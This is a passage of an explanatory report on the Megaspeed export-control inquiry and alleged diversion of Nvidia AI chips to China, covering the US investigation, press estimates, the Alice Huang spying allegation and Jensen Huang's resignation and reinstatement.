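A Commerce spokesperson said the department had acted "strictly by the book" and was enforcing its rules aggressively, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The joint statement came eight days after the first report of a pause. The departments wrote that they wanted to correct inaccurate information in the press, but they did not identify any report or error.

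They did establish that the government never dropped the case, and the Justice Department confirmed on the record that it was leading a criminal investigation, which until then only unnamed sources had described. They also gave official dates for the records request and the "no sell" decision. They did not mention Teter, Kessler or a pause, or explain why the case changed hands.

They also gave no date for the handover. They wrote that Justice took the lead "following this enforcement action", meaning the June check, which a reader would probably take to mean the summer of 2025. If so, Teter's August email went to agents who no longer led the case and could not have caused the transfer. But The New York Times described the Commerce inquiry as active in October 2025 and put the halt late in the year. The official wording also fits that account, because a handover in November, for example,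 would still have followed the June check. The letter or email in which Justice asked Commerce to stand down, if there is one, would settle the date.

The departments added that prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. These charges do not rebut the allegation that cases stalled at Commerce, because investigators who took their evidence to the FBI would have helped produce the same prosecutions.

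Democrats in Congress are examining whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials affected the inquiry, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

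### The New York Times investigation of October 2025

The New York Times first made the Commerce inquiry public on 9 October 2025, in an article that traced Megaspeed's owners and its Malaysian imports. Its reporters visited sites in four countries, reviewed shipment records, business registrations, photographs and videos, and interviewed more than 30 people. More than half a dozen current and former officials and other people familiar with the companies described the inquiry on condition of anonymity.

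The article's claims vary in strength. Customs data support its account of Megaspeed's purchases, and anyone with access to the same trade platform can check the data. The claim that Megaspeed's data centres served customers in China remotely rests on interviews and what reporters could learn at the sites, and the newspaper worded it cautiously. The newspaper had only officials' suspicions that chips were diverted, and the officials admitted they could not prove them.

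Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, responded with a letter, which his office published, asking the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed's ownership and its ties to American chip companies. The department had opened its investigation the year before.

In December 2025 Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported far more hardware than appeared to be running in its known data centres. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) summarises the comparison, and Tom's Hardware reports that US officials had noticed a similar gap. This is stronger evidence of diversion than a few boxes on one day, because it covers the company's whole stock. But the comparison depends on a complete list of data centres, and Megaspeed could have had chips in storage or at sites that nobody outside the company knew about.

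### Culper's report and its bet against Nvidia

Culper Research went much further in a report dated 13 May 2026. It estimated that smuggling may have accounted for more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, or over $43 billion, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to Zitron (2026), in *The Hater's Guide To Megaspeed*. Culper is a short seller and had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, so it stood to profit if readers believed the report.

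Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, thinks the bet makes Culper more credible. He argues that Culper must have been confident to risk a defamation suit if the accusation was false and unlimited losses if the share price rose. This argument has some merit, but a short seller can close its position soon after publishing, when the price has moved and nobody has had time to test the claims. The bet is good evidence that Culper expected the price to fall, but weaker evidence of whether the figure should be 20 per cent or 5.

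EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* puts Megaspeed's total purchases at up to $4.8 billion. Even if everything it bought had gone to China within that one fiscal year, it would make up only about a ninth of Culper's $43 billion total. Culper's estimate therefore depends mainly on other companies, and proof that Megaspeed diverted its chips would not confirm it.

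Zitron describes the $43 billion in one place as the product of a smuggling ring and in another as revenue that may have come from China. Only the second description would cover chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company lawfully rents by remote access.

### Nvidia's changing answers

In May 2025, the month Commerce asked for the Megaspeed records, Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that a Grace Blackwell system, at nearly two tons, is too heavy to carry off in a backpack, and that Nvidia's customers knew the rules and monitored themselves carefully.

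The argument about weight is not convincing, because most of what Speedmatrix had imported by then was ordinary eight-GPU servers, and a whole consignment of them had flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The broader claim was also hard to defend. Three months earlier, Singapore's police had arrested nine people over misleading statements about where AI servers would end up, and had charged three of them with fraud. The accusations had not been proved, but they were evidence. Jensen Huang's claim was easier to defend for Megaspeed in particular, since US officials had no conclusive evidence either.

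Nvidia gave The New York Times more specific answers that October. Its spokesman John Rizzo said the company had "engaged with the U.S. government" about Megaspeed and had visited its facilities several times, most recently that week. He said the visitors had found no evidence of diversion and had confirmed that Megaspeed was "running a small commercial cloud" of a kind that US rules allowed.

"Small" is a strange way for Rizzo to describe the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. He may have been comparing Megaspeed with Amazon or Microsoft. But if he was describing what Nvidia's staff saw, his remark, like Bloomberg's comparison, raises the question of where the rest of the hardware was.

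The article also does not mention the "no sell" list, although Nvidia had decided four months earlier to stop selling to Megaspeed. Readers who learned only that new orders had stopped could easily have concluded that Megaspeed had lost interest.

Nvidia later made a stronger claim, that it had counted every GPU. By then, Senator Elizabeth Warren had questioned the accuracy of its statements about diversion, given the Justice Department's recent smuggling cases. She did so in a letter of 1 June 2026 to Teter and the chair of the board's audit committee (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

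Jensen Huang had given up the general denial by December 2026. He told senators that he regretted to say he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, though Mollman and Feldman report that he still maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), he said in his opening statement that Nvidia had not knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them. On Megaspeed he wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." This statement about his belief could be true whether or not Megaspeed diverted chips.

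### What a count can prove

A complete count would be much better evidence than a tour of a data centre. If Nvidia had the serial number of every GPU that Megaspeed ever received, and found all of them at Megaspeed's sites on the same day, Megaspeed could not have sent any of them to China for good before then. The suspicions that began with the boxes in 2024 would look mistaken for that period.

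To check for missing chips, Nvidia would first have needed a complete list of the GPUs Megaspeed had bought. Most came from server makers, so Nvidia would have needed those companies' records. If the list was incomplete, Nvidia could find every chip on it and still miss others that had gone.

Inspectors also have to identify each chip. A GPU that is switched on can report its serial number to software, but somebody has to open a box to know what is inside. Jensen Huang's testimony is awkward for Nvidia because a team that Megaspeed kept away from some boxes could not have counted their contents. Nvidia's staff went back more than once and may have seen the contents later. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), but the government carried out those inspections, not Nvidia.

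If inspectors visit a company's data centres at different times, such as Johor one week and Indonesia the next, they could also, in principle, count the same servers at both unless someone compares the serial numbers.

Even an accurate count of the chips in a data centre can be out of date the next day. The Information reported in December 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained Blackwell chips through this weakness. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), companies installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for the equipment to pass inspection, then took it apart and shipped it to China. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate such a scheme and thought it far-fetched. If the report is right, passing inspection was part of the smuggling scheme, but the report relies on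 unnamed sources and does not concern Megaspeed.

Nvidia has since moved towards continuous checks. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software to prove where their data-centre GPUs are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. If the lawyers compare the serial numbers they find with the suppliers' shipping records, they would learn how many chips have left Megaspeed's sites, but not where those chips went.

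## The spying allegation and Jensen Huang's resignation and return, October and November 2026

Until late October 2026, public questions about Megaspeed were mostly about where its chips had gone. On 29 October, according to AFP's *AI and spies* (2026), The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang had been passing information to Beijing, and that Jensen Huang was the target of a Chinese spy plot. US agencies had classed Alice Huang as an intelligence asset, meaning someone who helps an intelligence service, usually without being on its staff. Their electronic surveillance of her also picked up Jensen Huang.

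Jensen Huang replied that their dealings were "normal and not unusual" contact with a customer. The public record at the time gave little reason to doubt him. The two had appeared together at the Taipei party in June 2024 and the dinner in May 2025, both times with other guests. But The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's affair* (2026) reported that Kang Wei, the investor who founded Hexi and Alice Huang's main business partner, had introduced the two Huangs and had known Jensen Huang for the past decade. If so, they had met long before Megaspeed took its name.

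On 6 November The New York Times went further and wrote that she was a spy for the Ministry of State Security, China's top intelligence agency (quoted in Slashdot's *China's Top Spy Agency Recruited Woman Who Targeted Jensen Huang*, 2026). According to Mollman's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China* (2026), the alleged operation was meant to gather information about American AI chips, and the ministry may also have hoped to get Nvidia to press for greater Chinese access to them.

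### The admission and the resignation

Two days later, Jensen Huang told Nvidia's staff in an email, published as *A Message to Our Company*, that he had been unfaithful to his wife. He did not name Alice Huang. The New York Times reported the same day that he had admitted to the board that he had had a relationship with an executive whom US intelligence believed to be working for China. He first publicly acknowledged the relationship with Alice Huang in early December, according to CNA's *Nvidia CEO said he was not 'in love' with Alice Huang* (2026).

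The board opened an independent investigation on 8 November under a committee of independent directors. Nvidia said the board had confidence in Jensen Huang and "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. That statement came before the investigators had started work. Nvidia announced that on 10 November the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

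The board accepted Jensen Huang's resignation as president, chief executive and director on 11 November, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice that US companies must file after major events. Nvidia announced the resignation the next day without giving a reason. Colette Kress, chief financial officer since 2013, also became interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent successor.

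The resignation is weak evidence about the spying allegation because Jensen Huang had another reason to go. The New York Times had since reported that he had also had an affair with a subordinate at Nvidia, and Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, links his departure to both relationships. A chief executive's relationship with a subordinate is a problem for a board even when no foreign government is involved.

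Nvidia also appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones. A separate chair can make it easier for a board to question the chief executive, but Jones, a director since 1993, had already worked with Jensen Huang for 33 years.

### The return on 23 November

People began calling for Jensen Huang's return almost immediately. By 15 November, more than 158,000 people, including Elon Musk, had signed an open letter asking for it. President Trump had suggested on 12 November that Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, should take over Nvidia, but later said he was open to having Jensen Huang back.

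During the earnings call of 17 November, the board ruled out Jensen Huang's return, Duffy and Towfighi (2026) reported in *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang’s return as CEO during earnings call*. The chair said the board "does not intend" to bring him back, according to Nolan (2026) in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*.

Six days later the directors voted unanimously to do so. Nvidia gave two main reasons. The board was satisfied with Jensen Huang's candour and ability to lead after a series of meetings with him, and "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident that his return posed no national security risk.

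Administration officials spent the preceding weekend working out how to get Jensen Huang reinstated and offered Nvidia assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. Trump publicly called for Huang's return on Sunday 22 November and spoke to him that day. On Monday, Trump told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). He would not say whether he had called into the board meeting, only that he was "represented" at it.

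Nvidia's directors had good reason to ask the government, because they could not see the classified intelligence. But the officials who answered were not neutral. Officials told The New York Times that Trump regarded Jensen Huang as a valuable ally and thought Nvidia essential to the economy and the stock market. The administration has not published the assessment behind its assurance, so outsiders cannot tell how much the assurance reflected the intelligence and how much it reflected what the president wanted.

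Trump also cited the attorney general's assurance that the government had no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). That does not clear Alice Huang, and it only partly answers the security question, because someone can unknowingly give a spy useful information without committing a crime.

The board also reinstated Jensen Huang without waiting for its own investigators, less than two weeks after Kim's firm started work. Nvidia said the investigation would continue to its conclusion and that he would cooperate. Kress returned to her finance job, and Jones stayed on as chair. Nvidia also set up a committee of independent directors on national security and export controls, and began looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee. Directors should then hear about the officer's doubts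 about a customer even if the chief executive does not want to raise them.

### The reported contacts with the Ministry of State Security

On 22 November, the day before the reinstatement, The New York Times published its most detailed account of the intelligence. The article, reprinted in The Straits Times as *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), reports that Alice Huang was in touch with an officer of the Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 until autumn 2026, and that she was in a relationship with Jensen Huang for at least part of that time. It also reports that US agencies had evidence that Kang Wei worked with the same ministry.

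The account rests on several unnamed people who know what US intelligence reports say. The article does not indicate that they heard the intercepted conversations themselves. Analysts wrote the reports from the raw material, the sources described the reports, and the newspaper described what the sources said. Details can go wrong at each step. The sources may also have passed on only the parts that suited them. The articles of 29 October, 6 November and 22 November probably draw on much the same intelligence, so they do not corroborate one another as separate investigations would.

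Some evidence still supports the account. Officials with direct knowledge of the briefings told the newspaper that, before the story broke, advisers had informed Trump at least twice about Alice Huang's links to the ministry and her closeness to Jensen Huang. His national security adviser gave one of the briefings. Advisers would probably not have raised this with the president twice unless they took the intelligence seriously. Trump played down the concerns both times and did not want to intervene. Shanklin (2026) noted in October, in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target*, that Trump reportedly chose to do nothing.

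Megaspeed's imports of advanced chips had stopped by late July 2025, so the reported contacts overlap with only the last few months of its buying and cannot explain how it became a large Nvidia customer in 2023 and 2024. Earlier contacts may still emerge, since US officials are trying to establish how long the two worked with Chinese intelligence.

Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for eight of the months in question, so any contacts during that time presumably took place by phone or message, or inside Singapore. Electronic surveillance would be a natural way to detect calls or messages.

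### Whether she acted for the ministry

Alice Huang could have been in contact with an intelligence officer without working for one. Her businesses built data centres with Chinese local governments, which gave her ordinary reasons to deal with officials. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies and citizens to help the intelligence services when asked. An officer might also have stayed in touch with her to question or monitor her.

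Evidence that she acted for the ministry would have to include more, such as instructions, payments or reports she sent back. The New York Times reported that the ministry had recruited her to collect intelligence on Jensen Huang, so US agencies may well have such evidence, but none is public. The newspaper has not described any particular secret she obtained. Its reporting that she and her family have many connections to Chinese defence contractors is relevant, but many people with such connections are not spies.

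The US intelligence reports also cite shipping records that show the part Alice Huang and Kang Wei played in a network of Southeast Asian companies. Those records could be important to the diversion case because they would show who ran the companies and perhaps where the goods went. They would not show whether Alice Huang or Kang Wei took orders from the ministry.

Trump and other allies of Jensen Huang have questioned whether Alice Huang was a spy. Trump's doubts deserve some weight because he has had access to the intelligence. But he also wanted Jensen Huang back at Nvidia, and he has not explained why he doubts the agencies' conclusion.

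Jensen Huang denies giving away secrets and says he did not believe she was a spy or an intelligence asset. Officials never gave him a defensive briefing, a warning to someone whom a foreign intelligence service is targeting, so he apparently had no official notice of the suspicion before the press reported it, which helps his account. They may have held back because a warning could have reached her and exposed the surveillance. Mollman found no public evidence that he knew of her alleged role or knowingly acted for China.

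### Whether Nvidia favoured Megaspeed

A relationship between the chief executives of a supplier and its customer is a conflict of interest even if neither has anything to do with spying. Nvidia's best chips were scarce, and a company that got them early could sign up customers while its rivals waited. Jensen Huang could in principle have had Megaspeed supplied sooner, or discouraged his staff from asking hard questions about it.

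There is no direct public evidence that he did either. Nvidia approved Megaspeed in 2023, before the first known meeting between the two Huangs in June 2024. In June 2025, a month after they attended the Taipei dinner, Nvidia's general counsel stopped sales to the company. Jensen Huang says he learned of that decision only later. So the relationship did not protect Megaspeed when the lawyers became worried, but this is little evidence of what he would have done himself.

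Some facts point the other way. Nvidia took only four days to approve the company, and Kang Wei had long known Jensen Huang, so a personal connection could have existed by then. In May 2025, Jensen Huang told reporters there was no evidence of chip diversion, a claim that benefited Megaspeed along with every other customer. But he had argued for years that American companies should be free to compete in China, and he had a clear commercial interest in saying so, so his public views are poor evidence that she influenced him.

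Nvidia's allocation records would be much more useful. Investigators could compare how long Megaspeed waited for its chips with how long similar neoclouds waited, before and after the relationship began. They would need the same records for Aivres, through which Megaspeed bought most of its servers. They would also need to know when the relationship began, which no one has established publicly.

Jensen Huang answered questions from House members under oath on 1 December, and the chairmen published the transcript three days later. *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors* (Bower, 2026) reports that, by the chairmen's count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times. Both chairmen had already suggested that they were dissatisfied with his answers. A witness can honestly forget small details in a full day of questioning, so the count alone shows little, but it makes Nvidia's written records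 more important.

### Replies from Beijing, Megaspeed and Alice Huang

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun rejected the spying allegation on 9 November as "entirely baseless vilification and smearing". Beijing later accused Washington of using the claims as a pretext for a technological "blockade". Governments almost always deny spying, whether or not the accusation is true, so the denial is only weak evidence against the allegation.

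Megaspeed has focused on export controls and on its distance from Alice Huang. On 12 November it said that it was investigating whether it had complied with the controls and that it would work with the US government. It has hired outside lawyers for the investigation and denies breaking the rules. The denial should carry less weight until the lawyers have finished, because Megaspeed cannot be certain it complied while it is still checking.

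Megaspeed said in its 15 November statement that Alice Huang officially left on 30 August 2025 and has no role there now. If that date is correct, she was still chief executive when the reported contacts with the ministry began that spring, but most of them took place after she left, when Megaspeed may have had no way of knowing about them.

Alice Huang has not commented publicly. She and Kang Wei did not respond when The New York Times asked them about the intelligence on 22 November.

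## The estimate of $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips, 10 November 2026

On 10 November 2026, the day Nvidia's independent directors hired outside investigators, the technology news site The Information reported in *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* that Alice Huang and Jensen Huang had known each other since at least 2023 and had a rapport that "facilitated the shipment" of at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The publication counted 240,000 restricted chips, mostly H100s and H200s, over about three years.

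That is far more than the roughly 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed imported. If all 240,000 were in China, they would matter a good deal to its balance with the United States. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 is about as powerful as two of Huawei's best chips, so 240,000 H100s would equal around 480,000 Huawei chips, almost a third of the number Huawei is expected to make in 2026. If most of the chips are instead in Malaysia and Chinese companies rent time on them, Washington could still cut off their access.

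### The companies around Century Litong

According to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, The Information describes a "labyrinth" of companies in China, Singapore and Malaysia, centred on Century Litong and connected to Megaspeed. Alice Huang allegedly built the network with members of her family.

Century Litong rents out powerful servers. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers to Alice Huang-Connected* (2026) describes it as a joint venture whose parent is Jiangsu Lettall Electronic. In 2023 Jiangsu Lettall disclosed that Century Litong's rental business used the large data centre in Shanghai's Songjiang district that Alice Huang's former employer, Hexi, had helped set up three years earlier.

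The fullest description of the network in English is EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026), which summarises a South Korean broadcast that cited Reuters, which in turn cited The Information. The two main companies it describes are Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and a Shanghai company founded in June 2023. The Shanghai company became a "preferred" cloud partner of Nvidia that October, which gave it priority access to chips. EconoTimes does not name this company, but it is almost certainly Century Litong, which China Money Network also calls an Nvidia preferred cloud partner.

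Priority access would have been of limited use to a company in Shanghai, because the October 2023 rule required Nvidia to get a licence to ship even an H800 to China. Century Litong could still have bought weaker chips such as the H20. But if most of the 240,000 chips were H100s and H200s, the network must have obtained them mainly through companies outside China, or illegally.

The links between Century Litong and Megaspeed therefore matter. EconoTimes, citing The New York Times, reports that Alice Huang bought Megaspeed's predecessor from 7Road in 2023 through a shell company in the British Virgin Islands. That would fill a gap in the ownership history, because Megaspeed's current owner, Swiftdata, did not exist until October 2023. EconoTimes also reports that an executive linked to Alice Huang kept directing data-centre construction in Malaysia for Megaspeed after she returned to Shanghai,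 and that another connected company sent engineers.

Shared people and owners can explain how a group of companies might coordinate its purchases, but they are not evidence that any particular server went from Johor to Shanghai.

Two later reports by The Information link Huang's network to Alibaba and DeepSeek. *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls* cites three people with direct knowledge who say that Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to her in 2022, months before the US controls took effect. The headline calls this a workaround, but there were no controls on these chips at the time. Either the people involved expected the controls, or an ordinary introduction later became useful for getting around them. *Alice Huang’s Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips*, which also relies on three people, reports that her network recently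 invested in the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The promise does not show that any chips were delivered, and the network could have kept it by renting DeepSeek computing power abroad.

### Who supplied the figures

The $7.5 billion estimate comes from two unnamed people who know Alice Huang, according to 星島頭條's *黃仁勳出軌︱美媒指黃樂靠關係 助75億美元晶片輸華* (2026), a Hong Kong report that relays Reuters. The figure of 240,000 chips appears alongside it and probably has the same origin. EconoTimes does not break down either number by company or year, or say how many chips any one customer used.

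The two people might have seen the network's purchase records, or they might be repeating what Alice Huang told them. She had a reason to exaggerate, because her business depended on convincing customers that she could get chips when others could not, and a large total would have helped her do so.

Other parts of the report can be checked against records. Company registrations would show when Century Litong was founded and who its shareholders are, and Nvidia knows when it made the company a partner. Customs data on Megaspeed's Malaysian imports support purchases of at least $4.6 billion. If the $7.5 billion includes those purchases, as seems likely, records support about three-fifths of the estimate. The other $2.9 billion or so rests mainly on what the two people said.

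The claim that the relationship secured the chips has weaker support than the claim that the network bought them. EconoTimes reports that when US controls held up Nvidia orders, Alice Huang used her connections with "Nvidia and others" to obtain supplies. It also reports that she met Jensen Huang in Shanghai, in Taiwan and at Nvidia's headquarters over the past three years, and that she claimed during a Taiwanese trade event in June 2024 that she could get him to come when she called. This suggests that she used her acquaintance with him to her advantage, but it does not show that he moved her orders forward or that his staff did so because of him.

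Taiwanese authorities monitored her movements at Washington's request, so there may be better evidence of the meetings than her own remarks. The dates would be useful because Nvidia's quick approval of Megaspeed looks more suspicious if the two Huangs were already close in early 2023 than if they first met at the Taipei party in 2024.

If Nvidia's sales staff introduced Alice Huang to Alibaba as a customer in 2022, as reported, she had a working relationship with Nvidia before Megaspeed took its name. Nvidia might then have supplied her because she brought large orders, whatever her relationship with its chief executive, Jensen Huang. That would be less of a personal scandal for him but would raise harder questions about Nvidia's sales department.

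### How the claim grew

The wording began to shift within The Information's own article. The summary says the rapport "facilitated the shipment" of the chips, while the headline says the two Huangs' ties "enabled" more than $7 billion of "Nvidia Chip Sales to China". "Enabled" implies that the sales would not have happened otherwise, and many readers would take "sales to China" to mean the chips are there.

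Other outlets went further. On the same day, 星島頭條 wrote that Alice Huang had helped bring the chips into China, and the Tom's Hardware headline said that she "helped move 240,000 banned chips into China". The next day, *不只黃樂還有她！傳姊妹花齊搭老黃 「螞蟻搬家」走私24萬顆晶片入陸* (2026), from the Taiwanese broadcaster Sanlih's 三立新聞網, said that all 240,000 had been smuggled into China a little at a time, "like ants moving house". By 13 November, Morales (2026), *How Shanghai fund manager Kang Wei introduced his wife Alice Huang*, was using the dollar figure as the size of a criminal enterprise, with a headline saying that Kang Wei had "built a $7.5 billion Nvidia AI GPU smuggling operation".

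Unlike the other reports, EconoTimes explained that Chinese companies received the chips "either directly or through rented computing capacity", and that the account did not establish how much reached China physically. Its headline, however, described the chips as reaching China.

Greek coverage shows both tendencies. On 15 November, Skai.gr's *Nvidia* (2026) reported that Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's advanced chips either by smuggling or by using data centres abroad. Two days later, Skai.gr's *Πώς η Άλις Χουάνγκ εξασφάλιζε πρόσβαση στα τσιπ της Nvidia* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation of Kang Wei's businesses, presented as fact the allegation that some of the chips Megaspeed bought went to China. But it added that Chinese public records do not prove that the chips ended up in data centres linked to Kang, or that Beijing told Megaspeed to buy them.

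An older figure for the total value of Megaspeed's purchases had also become a figure for alleged smuggling. In October 2025 The New York Times wrote that Megaspeed had been "poised to buy $2 billion" of Nvidia technology in mid-2024. On 10 November 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that Megaspeed had previously been accused of smuggling $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

### Bought, rented or in China

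The $7.5 billion is best read as an estimate of the value of the Nvidia chips that companies linked to Alice Huang bought. Some of those chips were used outside China to serve Chinese customers, and some may have gone to China, but neither amount can be worked out from the total.

Megaspeed's imports are the best-documented part of the network's total. The company had largely stopped buying advanced chips by late 2025, so if the total kept growing into 2026, other linked companies must have been buying them. Century Litong is the obvious candidate, but as a Shanghai company it could not lawfully have imported most of these chips.

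**Chips that Chinese customers used from abroad.** According to EconoTimes, Alibaba, Tencent and smaller AI companies used the network's computing power, partly to train models. Alibaba's role is the best documented. The two Alibaba agreements whose quantities match Speedmatrix's hardware orders would cover some 36,000 chips (15 per cent of 240,000), about half H200s and half GB300s. The true number could be much higher because other Alibaba contracts list more than a thousand large systems, but the contracts overlap, and nothing public confirms that Megaspeed fulfilled them all.

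Tencent's role is less clear. China Money Network reports that a Tencent spokesperson told Reuters the company had never had any commercial relationship with Megaspeed or its subsidiaries. This contradicts EconoTimes if EconoTimes meant that Tencent rented from Speedmatrix, but it does not rule out that Tencent rented from Century Litong or another company in the network.

The public evidence on chips in China covers a small fraction of the 240,000. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) reports that Chinese loan records Reuters examined in late November list up to 764 servers and modules worth $270 million, but do not establish that this equipment contained banned chips. That sum is less than 4 per cent of $7.5 billion. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that other filings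 place some Blackwell equipment at a Shanghai site tied to Huang. These records cover only equipment pledged to lenders, so the real number could be much larger.

The strongest reason to suspect a larger number is that nobody has publicly accounted for all of Megaspeed's imports. *爆买48亿美元，黄乐到底怎么做到的？* (茉莉聊聊天, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the trade, notes that Nvidia said it had checked the great majority of the equipment, including machines in storage. But some data-centre operators said that equipment Nvidia believed was at their sites was not there. One side must be wrong about those machines, though they could have been at a different site in Malaysia or Indonesia. The commentary adds that there is no evidence that the chips went to China illegally.

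### What the arithmetic can show

Dividing $7.5 billion by 240,000 gives $31,250 per chip. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion over 136,000 chips gives about $33,800. Speedmatrix's orders for H100 and H200 servers averaged around $30,500 per chip.

These prices are consistent, since Megaspeed's average should be somewhat higher than the network's because some of its chips are the more expensive Blackwell models. This suggests that the $7.5 billion is roughly what a large buyer would have paid for 240,000 chips in complete servers. It is probably not their resale value in China, where prices were much higher.

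But the match is not evidence that there were really 240,000 chips, because 24,000 chips worth $750 million would give the same price per chip. The two numbers may not be independent either. Someone who had heard that the network handled 240,000 chips could have multiplied that by a typical price to get $7.5 billion, and dividing one number by the other would then only recover that price.

Subtracting Megaspeed's purchases leaves about 104,000 chips for $2.9 billion, or roughly $28,000 each. That is slightly below the price Speedmatrix paid, but both totals are rounded minimums, so the difference means little.

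The totals in the press differ mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | Speedmatrix's imports into Malaysia, June 2024 to June 2025 | Customs data |
| $4.6 billion or more; about 136,000 GPUs | Megaspeed's imports in total | Import records reported by the press |
| At least $7.5 billion; 240,000 chips | Chips that the wider network obtained over about three years | Two unnamed people who know Alice Huang |
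| $13.3 billion | Megaspeed's contract approvals in 2024 and 2025, including deposits and loans | Internal records seen by Reuters |
| Over $43 billion | Nvidia revenue tied directly or indirectly to China in one fiscal year | Estimate by Culper, a short seller |

The $13.3 billion covers only one company but is larger than The Information's figure because the records include customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans as well as equipment orders, according to Newtalk's *路透：Megaspeed涉133億美元輝達AI硬體合約* (2026).

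Culper's estimate covers all of Nvidia's customers. Skai.gr's report of 15 November describes it as the share of revenue that came from China "directly or indirectly", which would include legal sales and chips outside China that serve Chinese customers. Nvidia itself reported $12.4 billion of revenue from the Chinese market in the six months to 26 July 2026, or 7 per cent of its total. Culper's figure also covers a single year. If the network's $7.5 billion was spread evenly over three years, that would be $2.5 billion a year, about 6 per cent of Culper's total. The Information's estimate could therefore be right even if Culper's was several times too high.

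### The alleged routes through Southeast Asia

ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026) summarises a Financial Times account of how chips might have got from Megaspeed to China. In that account, customers in China who wanted advanced Nvidia chips decided that an offshore shell company would help them get around the export controls. Megaspeed, under Alice Huang, persuaded Nvidia in 2023 that it was a suitable customer. Smugglers then allegedly took chips through several Southeast Asian countries and sold them on the Chinese black market for several times the original price. A company linked to Alice Huang is said to have played a key part inside China.

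This account differs from the one in which Megaspeed rented computing power to Alibaba as a cloud company, but both could be true of different machines. ChinaTechNews cautions that the exact route and the number of chips are unknown, so the Financial Times' report cannot be used to divide the 240,000 between the two businesses.

Higher prices in China help explain why anyone would take the risk. According to 茉莉聊聊天, Reuters reported in April 2026 that a server with eight B300 chips sold for about $550,000 in the United States and about 7 million yuan, or nearly $1 million, in China. That is a markup of about 80 per cent. 茉莉聊聊天 also says some sellers reportedly ask between 10 million and 20 million yuan, roughly three to five times the American price and closer to the Financial Times' description. But asking prices are a poor guide to what buyers pay, and the markup has to cover transport,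 bribes or false paperwork, and the risk of losing the goods.

Until November 2026, Alibaba could usually rent the same chips abroad legally, so it had little reason to pay double for smuggled ones. The buyers were more likely companies that wanted to control the hardware themselves, could not send their data abroad, or were on the Entity List.

US prosecutors allege that three people linked to Supermicro used a similar route, sending servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of them in two years. To get past inspections, the defendants allegedly left dummy servers in the warehouse after the real ones had gone. According to 茉莉聊聊天, surveillance images that the Justice Department released show people using a hair dryer to loosen the serial-number stickers on real servers so that they could put them on the dummies. Neither Megaspeed nor Alice Huang is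 a defendant, and the allegations remain unproved. If they are true, an inspector who compared the stickers with a supplier's list would not have noticed that any servers were missing.

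## The reported links to Huawei, 12 November 2026

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so it could not legally buy the chips that Megaspeed was buying. On 12 November 2026, the day Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation, the American broadcaster CNBC reported that Alice Huang had held interests in a chain of Chinese companies leading to a data centre that served Huawei. It also reported that companies linked to her helped supply Nvidia computing power to Huawei in about December 2023. The ownership chain is much better supported than the claim about Nvidia computing power, but several outlets conflated the two.

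### Tesari and its records

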